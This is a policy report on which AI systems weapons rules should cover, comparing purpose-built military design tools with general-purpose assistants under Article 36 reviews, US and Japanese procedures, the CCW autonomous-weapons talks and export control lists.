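# Which AI systems weapons rules should cover: tools built for weapons development and general-purpose assistants

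## The two kinds of AI system and the ways a rule can sort them

Governments regulate weapons through treaties, legal reviews, export licences and, more recently, laws on artificial intelligence (AI). These rules can apply to AI systems that could help people design, test or produce weapons. Some companies build AI systems specifically for that work. Others offer general-purpose assistants, such as public chatbots, which could help with part of it but have several protections against such use. Lawmakers have used very different tests to decide which of these systems the rules should cover, from a system's purpose to the amount of computing power used to build it.

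One weapons programme can use both kinds of AI. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) describes two uses of AI on the company's Next Generation Interceptor, a missile that shoots down other missiles. AI has shortened a manual design process that used to take years. Assistants based on large language models, the technology behind public chatbots, also look for faults that arise when several parts of the interceptor's software run at once. An engineer with a question about the shape of a fin might get a usable answer from either a specialised design model or a chatbot, but few people would regulate the two alike.

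A small model trained for a single engineering job can outperform much larger general-purpose models. *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) connected language models to a rocket simulator and tested them on reaching a target altitude and landing precisely. The leading general models of early 2025 had sound engineering knowledge, but they made poor use of the simulation results and levelled off below human performance. Simonds then trained a small model on the tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and it beat both the leading models and human experts. General models have improved a great deal since, so the ranking may have changed.

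### Four kinds of system

A purpose-built weapons tool is an AI system built, or trained on special data, to help develop, test or produce military equipment. *Physics AI Models Have Potential to Speed Weapon Development* (Tegler, 2026) describes how the Californian startup Luminary Cloud builds such tools for submarines and uncrewed combat aircraft. Luminary's software uses a client's engineering and experimental data to run thousands of simulations, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and the company trains a model on the results. An engineer can then submit a new shape and see its predicted performance almost at once. Luminary says the predictions are accurate to within one percent, depending on the data. Dan Turner, who leads an AI initiative at Sandia National Laboratories, told Tegler that these models typically work well on problems very close to their training data, and that the real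 test is how they perform on problems further from it.

Civil specialist models are narrow scientific models that researchers build for peaceful work, such as drug or protein design, but that could also be used in weapons work. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that one such model, the protein model ESM3, might give some "uplift" to a biological weapons effort, meaning an improvement over what a person can do with existing tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most biological AI tools are open-weight, which means anyone can download their weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

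A general-purpose assistant helps the public with a wide range of tasks. The assistants discussed here have layered protections: training to refuse dangerous requests, smaller AI systems called classifiers that check requests and answers, monitoring, account checks, and security for the model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several large developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

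The last kind is the restricted-access version, which runs on the same model as a public assistant but lifts some protections for approved users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls its two products "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

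Some systems fall between these two kinds. The engineering software company PhysicsX sells LGM-Aero, a model that predicts aerodynamics and structural stresses for "a large class of flying shapes", as Aviation Week's *Physics-Based AI Promises To Accelerate Aerospace Design Optimization* reports. Customers can train it further on their own data, so an airliner company and a missile company could turn the same model into a civil tool and a weapons tool.

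Nearly all of this technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civil and military uses, but systems can be dual-use in different ways. A chatbot, like electricity, helps with almost everything, including weapons work. Some biological models have a more direct overlap, because the same ability serves medical research and weapons development. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares a pledge of "no AI" in warfare to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". States did try to regulate particular products of industry, such as submarines and poison gas, with mixed success. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that even "military AI" is too broad a category to regulate, since it includes logistics software as well as autonomous weapons.

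### The rules and their aims

The term "weapons-related regulation" loosely covers several bodies of law. Arms control treaties bind states, and CNAS sorts them by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Nonproliferation agreements try to prevent access to the underlying technology. Bans, such as the one on landmines, leave the technology available but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. Other treaties cap the number of weapons or restrict their use in war. An AI design tool is used before a weapon exists, so only nonproliferation agreements and bans on development are likely to apply to it.

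Weapons reviews aim instead to keep a state's own armed forces within the law. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out this duty. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts it among the few rules of the law of war that also apply in peacetime.

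Export controls govern what leaves a country and who receives it, often to limit a rival's military. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to slow China's military modernisation (Gupta and Reddie, 2026, *The LLM Mirage*). AI safety law focuses more on misuse by private persons. A recital of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, lists lower barriers to weapons development among the risks of powerful models.

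Because laws have different aims, the same system can be acceptable under one and a problem under another. A law against private misuse has little bearing on a submarine-design model at a navy's own contractor, but sending that model abroad may require a licence.

### Seven criteria

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, advises lawmakers to define what a rule covers by describing the risky systems instead of using the word "AI". Schuett suggests describing them by how developers make them, what people use them for, and what they can do, but weapons rules need additional criteria.

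A rule can sort AI systems by intended purpose, which is also what separates a bayonet from a carving knife. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a purpose that the treaty does not prohibit. Export law has a similar "specially designed" test, which depends on whether someone made an item for a controlled military or dual-use purpose. CNAS recommends rules about intent for new technologies because drafters are bad at predicting technical details. For example, the Hague Declarations of 1899 banned projectiles filled with poison gas but did not mention canisters, and Germany exploited the gap in the First World War.

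A rule can also sort systems by how developers built them and what data they used, much as an organic label depends on how a farmer grew a carrot rather than how it tastes. The Washington Times (2025) reports this kind of difference between models trained on text from across the internet and a spacecraft-design model that uses only the laws of physics and researchers' data. But developers can avoid such a rule by changing their methods. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of European law on genetically modified crops, which targets one laboratory technique. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which also change a plant's genes but fall outside the rule.

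Gupta and Reddie would treat an AI system as weaponised if someone deliberately uses it to cause harm or gain a military advantage, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so, whatever its developer intended. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets falls outside their definition.

A compute threshold applies a rule to any model whose training took more than a set number of calculations. That number is easy to measure, and regulators can check it without knowing what anyone will do with the model. However, it is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

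Catch-all export controls let officials require a licence for items that are not on a control list because of who will receive them or how they will be used. Such a control could cover any AI system, however harmless its design.

A rule can depend on what protections are in place. For example, a homeowner may keep a swimming pool if it is fenced. An AI rule of this kind would treat a model with strong safeguards more leniently than the same model without them. It rewards developers for adding safeguards, but it also requires someone to judge how well they work.

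Finally, a rule can distinguish access to a model through a service from possession of its weights. A cloud provider can refuse a customer or cut one off, but whoever holds the weights can run the model unobserved and alter it, and may be able to remove its protections. Tegler reports that Luminary's models run on a secure cloud and that the company also planned copies for clients to run on their own premises for sensitive or classified work.

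Restricted-access versions are hard to sort by several of these criteria. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so a rule can distinguish them by their protections or users, but not by training data or computing power. The result of a capability test can depend on whether the model's safeguards are on or off during the test.

### Covering too much and too little

Schuett calls a rule's definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation, given the rule's aim, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. In European law, an over-inclusive definition violates proportionality, the principle that a measure should go no further than its aim requires. An under-inclusive definition makes the rule ineffective.

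Compute thresholds can cover harmless systems and miss small military ones. They could cover climate models, which need a lot of computing power but threaten nobody, as Wang and colleagues point out. Yet Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, according to Gupta and Reddie, who also describe a Chinese-origin dataset for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Those systems help aim weapons rather than design them, but the small rocket-design model that Simonds trained suggests that compute thresholds would miss some design tools too. A purpose test covers Luminary's submarine model but misses protein models and chatbots, because their makers had no weapon in mind.

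Schuett recommends combining criteria, for example by regulating only facial recognition systems that police forces use and that developers built with a particular training method. This makes a rule more precise and spares harmless systems, but each added requirement also exempts more systems, some of which may be dangerous. A rule that applies when a system meets any one of several conditions covers more systems, but some of those may be harmless. Whether it is worse to miss dangerous systems or to cover harmless ones depends on the weapon. A missed system that helps someone make a pathogen could do irreversible harm. Covering too many systems also hurts people, including medical researchers and small laboratories, which often cannot afford the reporting and secure facilities that large firms can.

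### Whether general-purpose AI is a workable target

Wang and colleagues doubt that general-purpose AI is a sensible thing to regulate. Developers of a task-specific system, such as one that scores loan applicants, know what it is for and can test it against known outcomes. Its risks resemble those of other systems that make decisions about people, so rules on fairness and transparency can cover the whole group. General-purpose models learn by predicting missing pieces of their training data, with no particular use in mind. People then use them for children's stories, legal drafts and computer code, and each use has its own dangers. The models' common features are mostly technical, such as their size and the computing power behind them. Rules aimed at the models end up targeting those features and become "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues would rather regulate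 uses and consequences.

The argument is strongest against general AI laws that try to deal with every harm at once. Weapons rules avoid part of this difficulty because their aim is narrower. A regulator can ask how much any model, general or specialised, helps someone make a nerve agent. Wang and colleagues accept rules based on technical features if rules about uses are impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the harms. Biological weapons are among their examples of a risk that might qualify.

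Their doubts about testing are harder to dismiss, because benchmark tasks often look little like real work, and later training or a different prompt can change what a model does. These problems weaken Gupta and Reddie's proposal to use capability tests to decide which systems need controls. They recommend continuous testing on practical tasks by evaluators independent of the developers, but concede that companies could tune their models to the tests. The line between the two types of system is also not always clear. Wang and colleagues still count a general-purpose model as general-purpose after someone has trained it further for one task. Their definition would therefore include the model that Simonds trained to design rockets.

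Some of the most effective controls may be those on materials, equipment and laboratories, which a person who wants a biological weapon needs as well as advice. Wang and colleagues urge regulators to strengthen these barriers and to check which of them AI weakens. Screening orders for hazardous biological material works the same way whether the buyer consulted a chatbot, a protein model or a textbook, but it works less well if an AI system finds a way to make a weapon from ingredients nobody screens.

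## AI tools built to develop military equipment, and the reviews that apply

A purpose test easily covers tools built for weapons development. But export law rarely applies when an armed force uses such a tool at home, because nothing is exported, and the European Union's AI Act excludes systems that serve only military purposes. That leaves mainly legal reviews of new weapons and defence ministries' own procedures for approving them. Officials wrote both for weapons, and it is less clear how far they apply to the software that engineers use to design a weapon.

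### What the tools do

Many of these tools, including Luminary's, are surrogate models, which learn from simulation results to predict what the simulator would produce. A detailed conventional simulation can take a supercomputer days, so engineers use the surrogate to screen many designs and run the full simulation only on the promising ones.

Nuclear-weapons laboratories have a special need for fast simulation. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and its laboratories have since relied on computer models and smaller experiments to maintain the country's warheads. Some of these experiments take place at the National Ignition Facility in California, where lasers heat a capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears et al., 2025) describes a model that combines simulations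 with the results of earlier experiments. Before the December 2022 experiment, the first to release more energy than the lasers had delivered, the model gave a probability of ignition above 70 percent. One success is little evidence that this percentage was accurate, since a forecast of 55 percent would have seemed just as good afterwards. The facility also does research on fusion power, so even this tool is not purely military.

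Chemists use machine learning to search for new explosives and propellants. Making and testing a new compound is slow and dangerous, so they usually estimate its properties first, with quantum physics calculations that need a lot of computing power. *Applying machine learning techniques to predict the properties of energetic materials* (Elton, Boukouvalas and colleagues, 2018) describes models trained to estimate these properties directly from a molecule's structure. The dataset had only 109 molecules, yet the paper reports acceptable errors on molecules that the models had not seen. With so few examples, it is hard to know how well the models would work on an unfamiliar type of compound.

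For aircraft, submarines and missiles, the published figures come mostly from the companies that sell or use the tools, such as Luminary and Lockheed Martin. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures because they do not have the designs or test data.

Other tools produce training data for the weapon itself. A weapon that recognises targets through a camera must be trained on many labelled images, and armed forces often lack good ones, for example of vehicles in poor light. Boulanin (2025) explains in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, could supply synthetic images that resemble what a weapon's sensors would record. Computer-vision researchers disagree about how useful this is, and some have found that training on synthetic data makes a model worse.

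All these tools use much the same methods as those in civil engineering and chemistry. They are military because of their data, which come from weapons tests, records of earlier designs, and simulators that few people outside a government laboratory are allowed to run. The users are usually employees of a defence ministry or its contractors, and many have security clearances. Secrecy keeps the tools away from criminals and amateurs, but it also means that hardly anyone outside the programme can judge how well they work, so any independent check would have to come from the state's own reviewers.

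### Article 36, step by step

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds only states that have joined the protocol. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), the prevailing view is that the article does not reflect customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states. The United States and Turkey have not joined, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. In September 2026, Turkey's delegate told other governments that Turkey would carry out legal reviews only in line with its own obligations, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

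Reviewers first decide whether an item is a weapon, a means of warfare or a method of warfare. These terms cover arms, the systems that operate them and the ways forces use them. Reviewers then ask whether the item is new. Under the ICRC's guide, a weapon is new if the state is acquiring it for the first time, even if other armies already have it. Changing how an existing weapon works can also require a new review.

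The duty to review a weapon starts while a ministry is still studying the idea. A state that buys a weapon abroad has to do its own review instead of relying only on the seller's.

Next, the reviewers compare the weapon's expected use with the law. They check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, then apply general rules, such as the bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed at a specific military target. Article 36 also refers to any other international law that binds the state. Some lawyers take this to include human rights law, and the UN Human Rights Committee has linked the right to life to legal reviews of new weapons, as Reinhold and colleagues note. If the reviewers find a problem, the state can restrict how its forces use the weapon, change the design or give the weapon up. The state does not have to publish the result of the review.

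Article 36 requires states to review weapons, means and methods of warfare. It does not cover design tools, such as a wind tunnel or a surrogate model of a submarine's hull, even though engineers use them during study and development. Those stages only determine when a state must carry out its review. A tool can still affect the timing. A navy that has commissioned a model to improve the shape of a new submarine is probably already studying or developing the submarine, in which case its duty to review the submarine has begun.

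Lawyers disagree more about software that advises soldiers and commanders, such as the Gospel, which Israel has used in Gaza to analyse surveillance information and preselect targets. Some commentators would review such decision-support software if it is integral to military decision-making and makes the law of war harder to apply. Others think Article 36 covers it only if a state has explicitly chosen to extend its reviews beyond weapons. Reinhold and colleagues, who set out both positions, call the legal situation unclear.

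Even the broader position would exclude most design tools, because they help engineers choose a shape or a material, while the lawyers in this dispute are concerned with decisions about attacks. But some tools could be used for both. A model that predicts the damage from a warhead might first help engineers design it and later help planners estimate the harm to civilians near a target. On the broader view, the second use could require a review even if nobody had changed the software.

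The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is more broadly worded. It calls for legal reviews of military AI capabilities, which Reinhold and colleagues take to include any AI whose use might affect compliance with humanitarian law. A design tool could qualify if its errors made a weapon less predictable, but the declaration is not legally binding.

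Target-recognition models are easier to classify because they become part of the weapon. If a weapon finds and attacks targets by itself, the review will probably have to cover its software as well as its sensors and the vehicle or aircraft that carries it. The image generator that helped train the software is not itself under review, but its errors can carry over into the weapon. Boulanin warns that inaccurate or biased synthetic data could lead a weapon to mistake civilians for legitimate targets. A reviewer who wants to know when the weapon might fail therefore has to ask where its training images came from and treat the generator as part of the evidence.

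A weapon that keeps learning in the field may no longer behave as it did when reviewers approved it. Some lawyers suggest continuous monitoring or periodic reviews after deployment. Reinhold and colleagues say states should arguably ban such learning in weapons that identify and attack targets without further human input.

Article 36 places no direct duty on the private companies that build many of these tools. Some commentators argue that a state must carry out a review if it sponsors a company's research into the military use of a technology, or if its companies make weapons for export. Even then, the review would cover the weapon rather than the contractor's design software.

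Like design tools, civil specialist models (such as protein models), general-purpose assistants (such as chatbots) and restricted-access versions do not need an Article 36 review just because a weapons engineer consulted them. This holds even if the developer has lifted some of a chatbot's protections for that engineer, because those protections guard against misuse by the public, while the review examines what a weapon will do in war. Any of these systems could come closer to needing a review if an armed force made it part of how it selects targets. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, include a military language model, Scale AI's Defense Llama, in a list of systems for command and targeting.

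### American and Japanese procedures

The main American procedure for autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It covers the design, development, testing, purchase and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The 2023 version excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber operations, mines and systems that are not weapon systems.

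The directive sorts weapons by how much they do on their own and what they attack. Most semi-autonomous weapons can go through the normal procurement process, and so can some autonomous weapons that operators supervise, such as those that defend a crewed ship or base against a sudden missile attack. Other autonomous weapons need approval from a group of senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces receive them. The officials check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, that developers have tested the system in realistic conditions, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' review when the military need is urgent.

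A model that designs a missile is not a weapon system, so it does not need this approval. The directive's testing requirements could affect it indirectly if the Pentagon relied on its predictions as evidence that an autonomous missile works. Those requirements would not affect the fusion model at the National Ignition Facility, because the facility belongs to a Department of Energy laboratory.

Japan's Ministry of Defense announced its own rules in June 2025. At the *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025), the minister said Japan wanted to use AI to maintain its defences as warfare changed and the population declined. The provisional translation gives the rules' title as guidelines on the responsible application of AI "in the Research and Development of Defense Equipment". An engineer might well read that title as including the AI tools that help design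 the equipment.

The English version of the rules has a clearer title, *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development of AI-Equipped Defense Systems* (2025), so the guideline is about equipment that contains AI. The ministry's summary, *Responsible AI Application Guideline* (2025), supports this reading. It describes the scope as research and development of defence systems for the ministry and the Self-Defense Forces, and traces the guideline to a section on "AI-based Equipment" in the ministry's AI strategy of July 2024. A radar that uses AI to recognise aircraft would be covered, but an ordinary shell designed with the help of AI would not.

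The guideline sets out a three-stage review, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'... Restrictions on Development of Uncontrollable Weapons*. Officials first classify equipment as high or low risk, depending on how much the AI influences its destructive capability. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review and a technical review. The ministry will not permit research or development of lethal weapons in which AI selects and engages targets without human intervention.

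Japan's procedure is stricter in this respect than the American one, which allows such weapons once senior officials approve them. It may be weaker in practice, though, because the ministry's own officials do the screening. The Japan Times reports that this makes objectivity a key challenge, and that the guideline's effectiveness also depends on how much AI data companies disclose, since some of it is their intellectual property. Disclosure would be even harder to secure for design tools, because the data behind them may be a contractor's most valuable asset.

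Simmons-Edler and colleagues would replace labels such as "autonomous" with a test of how military AI behaves. A system would need extra oversight if it relies on machine learning that creates particular risks, such as failure in unfamiliar surroundings, and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice. This test would cover the decision-support software that Article 36 may miss and exclude simple homing weapons, which some definitions of autonomous weapons include by accident. It would also exclude most design tools, because they don't advise on whom or what to attack.

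### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules. Government experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed.

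Much of the disagreement is about whether existing law is enough. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that at a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions and wanted states to choose their own methods of human control. Austria's delegate feared that separate national interpretations would undermine international law. The Swiss president of the November conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that members had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately.

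The expert group adopted a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon on 4 September 2026, which Aurel Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The definition describes one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, and without intervention by a human operator. Before the adoption, the group's chair told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do. According to the United Nations transcript, the group had considered definitions based on a system's primary function or the purpose behind its design, but did not adopt them.

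Design tools, protein models and chatbots therefore fall outside the definition, because they cannot engage a target. The definition is based on capability, but the only capability that counts is attacking a target, which does not include designing something that attacks targets.

The definition is less clear about software that supports a weapon in use. Earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under the old wording. The new wording is looser. The chair believes it means the same, but Sari argues that it could include anything in a network that is capable of contributing to an attack, and that states might then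 have to review such components under Article 36. A design tool used only during development, years earlier, would still fall outside the definition. The same model might become a component if an armed force later connected it to a targeting network, for instance to predict which missile could reach a ship.

Other parts of the drafts cover how states develop autonomous weapons. Under the December 2025 version, states were to take its prohibitions into account during design and development, test weapons with realistic simulations and reduce bias in data sets. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged governments to keep the testing duties in the summer draft, including the requirement that a weapon identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably. Such duties could affect development tools without naming them. A simulation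 is good evidence of a weapon's reliability only if the simulation is itself reliable, and a state that wants to remove bias from synthetic images has to examine the system that generated them.

Turkey's delegate stated for the record that nothing in the September report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require states to share source code or training data. The statement does not bind other states, which could still require their own contractors to show the data to national reviewers. But states would find it much harder to agree to share it with foreign inspectors, particularly in talks that require consensus.

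### Whether reviewing the weapon is enough

Defence ministries have a good argument that design tools need no rules of their own. The weapon does the harm, and the state that uses it is responsible under international law however its engineers designed it. Tests on the prototype should reveal any mistakes the tool makes. A separate legal review of every tool would also occupy lawyers and test engineers who could be examining weapons. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons already forbid states to develop such weapons by any means, which would include AI tools.

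This is convincing for a wing or a hull, which engineers can build and measure, but less convincing if the tests depend on the same AI as the design. Suppose a team uses a surrogate model to choose a missile's shape, then uses the same model to predict how the missile will behave in conditions that are too expensive to test. An error in the model would both worsen the design and hide the fault. The risk is greatest for unusual designs, since surrogate models are most reliable close to their training data. Nuclear warheads are an extreme case, because a state that has given up explosive testing cannot detonate a complete weapon to check that it works.

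Target recognition has a similar weakness. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe. It may perform worse in the tropics, and such failures can be hard to detect in advance because the models are partly opaque. Reviewers who looked only at the test results might approve the weapon. If they also knew how developers had trained and adjusted the model, they could ask for tests in other places.

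The argument also holds only if someone reviews the weapon properly. Article 36 does not bind every state, reviews are often secret, and the reviewers may work for the ministry that wants the weapon. These problems affect all weapons, but AI makes them worse if only the developers understand how a system reached its results.

One modest solution would be to include the tools in the weapon's review. Developers would have to record which AI models influenced the design and the tests, what data those models were trained on, and which of their predictions physical measurements had confirmed. Reviewers could then concentrate on the unconfirmed predictions. States could do this under existing procedures, without deciding whether a design model is itself a means of warfare or reviewing every piece of engineering software a contractor owns.

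Better weapons reviews would not stop another state from obtaining the tool. A review covers one weapon, but a design model can help make many more, including for someone other than its first owner. A rival that stole a trained submarine-design model would gain some of the benefit of years of experiments without repeating them. Secrecy laws and contractors' security measures are meant to prevent such theft at home, while export controls cover sales and transfers abroad.

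## Export control lists and software designed for weapons

Export controls apply to many of the design tools that weapons reviews leave out. A company that wants to sell a submarine-design model abroad will usually need a licence, because the control lists cover software for developing weapons as well as the weapons themselves. But the lists depend heavily on the developer's intent, so they work better for purpose-built tools than for general-purpose assistants.

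### How the lists work

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996, keeps the main international lists of arms and dual-use goods. Each member applies these lists through its own law. In the European Union, for instance, the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) binds every member state. It combines Wassenaar's dual-use list with those of similar groups for missiles and for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The 2025 version is the first to add items that these groups had not agreed on, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates Dual-Use Control List*. The EU could therefore list a type of AI without waiting for other countries.

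Arms are covered by a separate list, the EU's Common Military List, which uses the same numbering as Wassenaar's munitions list. In both, entry ML21 covers software and ML22 covers technology. In export law, "technology" means information, such as blueprints, formulas and manuals, as well as technical help.

ML21 covers software "specially designed or modified" for the development, production, operation or maintenance of listed equipment. The list defines development as every stage before serial production, including design research and the testing of prototypes, so a model that predicts the drag on a new military submarine easily qualifies. ML21 also names some software separately, such as programs for offensive cyber operations and for simulating weapon systems. One of these items, software "for determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons", does not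 mention military purpose, so it could cover a model that a civil emergency service uses to predict how a nerve agent would spread.

The United States controls these exports under two sets of rules. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the "defense articles" on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. The EAR also cover some military items that the president has decided no longer need the stricter ITAR controls. A 2013 rule in the Federal Register created this group, the "600 series", starting with certain aircraft and engine parts and related software. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), exporters check the munitions list first, and an entry that names their item takes precedence over a general paragraph on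 specially designed items. An item not on the munitions list may still fall under the EAR.

### Specially designed software

In a 2026 analysis, Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI explains how export controls apply to AI algorithms, training data and trained models. To see how the tests work, suppose a missile maker has trained an image-recognition model on its own pictures so that its missiles can pick out warships, and wants to send the model to a partner abroad. The company's engineers also use an off-the-shelf language model, through an ordinary subscription, to write code and answer technical questions.

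The first test is whether the software is on a control list or was specially designed or modified for a listed item. The missile is on the munitions list and the recognition model helps operate it, so ML21 covers the model. The language model is not on any list and its developer made it for general use, so this test does not cover it.

The American version of this test first catches many items with a broad definition, then releases some through exceptions. The ITAR definition, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Specially designed*, catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or functions described on the munitions list. It also catches any software for use in or with a defense article. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* explain that the EAR's similar definition needed a broader catch for parts and software than for complete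 products. The ITAR's broad wording clearly catches the recognition model, and it might even catch the language model if engineers use it to work on the missile's software.

The exceptions would then exempt the language model. One applies to general-purpose software whose developers had no particular product or type of product in mind. Another applies if the developers knew that people would use the software both with defense articles and with products that are not on the munitions list. Developers who rely on either exception need documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts. A chatbot company should have many such documents. The missile maker's contracts would show that it built the recognition model for a missile.

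Requiring documents makes intent easier to check, because an exporter cannot simply invent a civil purpose at the time of sale. But a developer that expects military customers can still qualify if it also expects civil ones. PhysicsX might be in this position, because its aerodynamics model could serve both airliner and missile companies. A dishonest company could add a civil product to its early business plan just to qualify, so officials would have to judge whether the plan was serious.

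A third exception, which depends less on intent, releases software that matches the function, performance and form of software already used in a product that is in production and not on the munitions list. If the missile maker had taken its recognition model unchanged from a civilian drone, the model might qualify.

Because ML21 includes the words "or modified", it could cover a general-purpose AI model adapted for weapons work. If the missile maker trained the language model further on its own missile records, ML21 could cover the new version even though the original remained free of controls. According to JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, AI source code may count as controlled technical data if someone designed or modified it for a defense article, and model weights may also come under control. Under the ITAR text reproduced by Casemine, defense articles generally remain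 subject to the rules after integration into an unlisted product, so a fishing boat with the missile's recognition model on board would still need an ITAR licence to leave the country.

Regulators can also list AI software by what it does. In 2020, the US Commerce Department put immediate export controls on AI software that automatically detects and identifies objects remotely (Carlin, Spiliotes and colleagues, 2020). Such an entry can cover a civil product that the weapons entries would not.

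### Required technology

The second test applies to information rather than software. ML22 covers technology that is "required" to develop, produce or operate a listed item. Wassenaar defines "required" technology as information needed to achieve or exceed the performance, characteristics or functions that the list controls, which excludes background knowledge that is merely useful.

SIPRI suggests looking for evidence at each stage of building an AI system, from setting goals and preparing training data to choosing a learning method and training the model. The basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as required, even if the finished model does. Training data becomes more revealing as people select, structure and label it, because their choices reflect what they want the model to do. An unlabelled photograph of a harbour could be used for almost anything,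 but thousands of them taken from the height and angle of an approaching missile, with every destroyer marked, are fairly clearly meant for missile targeting.

Arms makers often collect and label their own data or pay someone to create a private data set, which makes both the data and the resulting model easier to classify. The missile maker's labelled pictures probably count as required technology themselves, so the company might need a licence even to send them to a labelling firm abroad. The pictures would still be controlled if a coastguard could also use them, because required technology stays under control even when it has civil uses.

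Simulation data can indicate a model's purpose just as clearly without labels. Thousands of simulations of one submarine's hull have an obvious subject, and so does the surrogate model a company trains on them. Language models, by contrast, learn mostly from unlabelled text on many subjects. SIPRI makes an exception for models that learn from unlabelled data, because how the data was prepared is weaker evidence of their purpose.

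According to eCFR's *Technical data*, the ITAR also exclude general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach. Much of what the language model has learned about missiles is of this kind. The model as a whole passes the second test, though a particular answer might not.

Many cases are harder than these two. Some developers build data sets and models for a wide range of uses and sell them off the shelf, but armed forces can put them into weapons. SIPRI warns that controlling every transfer of such products would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. States also disagree about how strictly to interpret "specially designed", so a model might need a licence in one country but not in another.

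### Public availability and catch-all controls

The third test exempts information that is already public and, usually, software that anyone can buy without restriction. The recognition model does not qualify, since the missile maker keeps it secret. Any subscriber can use the language model, but giving subscribers access is not selling them the weights, which the provider may never have sold or published. In that case, a foreign buyer of the weights could not rely on this exemption, although the earlier tests might still leave the sale free of controls.

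Basic scientific research is also exempt. The EU's military list defines it as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. The models that Elton and colleagues trained to predict the properties of explosives may be too practical to qualify, but their published methods are in the public domain. If a weapons laboratory used the same methods to train a model on secret test results, ML21 and ML22 could cover that model.

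The last test is the catch-all, which, according to SIPRI, applies to unlisted items destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. The recognition model already needs a licence. The language model usually wouldn't need one if engineers in an allied country used it to work on an ordinary anti-ship missile, but it would if the customer were designing a missile to carry nuclear warheads.

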